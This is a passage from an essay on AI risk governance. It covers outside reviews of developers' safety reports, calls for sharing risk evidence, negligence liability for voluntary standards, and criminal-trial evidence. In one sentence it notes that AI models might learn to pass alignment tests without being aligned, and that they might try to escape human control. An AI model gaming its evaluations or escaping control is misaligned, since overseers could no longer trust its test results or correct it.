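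Both reviews also came months after the models they covered. Reviewers can check a developer's judgement, rather than just comment on it, only if they finish before the developer decides. Who chooses the reviewers also matters, since the auditors in Moore's study were more lenient towards a company that had supposedly hired them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

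Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying or auditing developers' claims about risk. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to share the evidence itself so that researchers can develop standards. Until they do, an outside reviewer mostly offers a second opinion, which is still worth having because the reviewer has less to gain from being optimistic.

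### How a paper trail raises the standard of care

Voluntary safety documents may also matter in court after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through negligence law. Courts consider what is customary in an industry, but can demand more. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio missed weather warnings and lost its cargo in a storm. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

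By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors also skipped a test. If one company publishes a cheap and effective way to detect a dangerous ability, the others will find it harder to argue that they couldn't reasonably have been expected to use it. A company's own framework can also raise the standard it is held to, since a lawyer can ask why it ignored a precaution it had called necessary.

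This seems to give developers a reason to write down as little as possible, but Kierans and colleagues think responsible companies, at least, have reason to keep good records. They cite research on the nuclear industry, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of risk management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where officials and companies followed formal procedures but overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge", according to another study. They also suggest that a federal body could certify developers in return for a cap on their liability, as American law does for nuclear operators. A cap would encourage good records, but the public would bear any losses above it.

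Liability works by making a company pay after it causes harm, which limits its use against the largest risks. No company could pay for the deaths of millions of people, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

In a criminal trial, the same documents would be evidence, but they would not decide the case. A prosecutor could use the director's published 5% estimate to prove that she knew of the risk, and her framework to show what her own company had considered too dangerous. She could use her records to show that she had taken outside warnings seriously. A jury could take her compliance with SB 53 into account but still find the risk unjustifiable, because compliance does not depend on whether the risk is justified. Filing a report late would violate SB 53 but show almost nothing about whether she was reckless.
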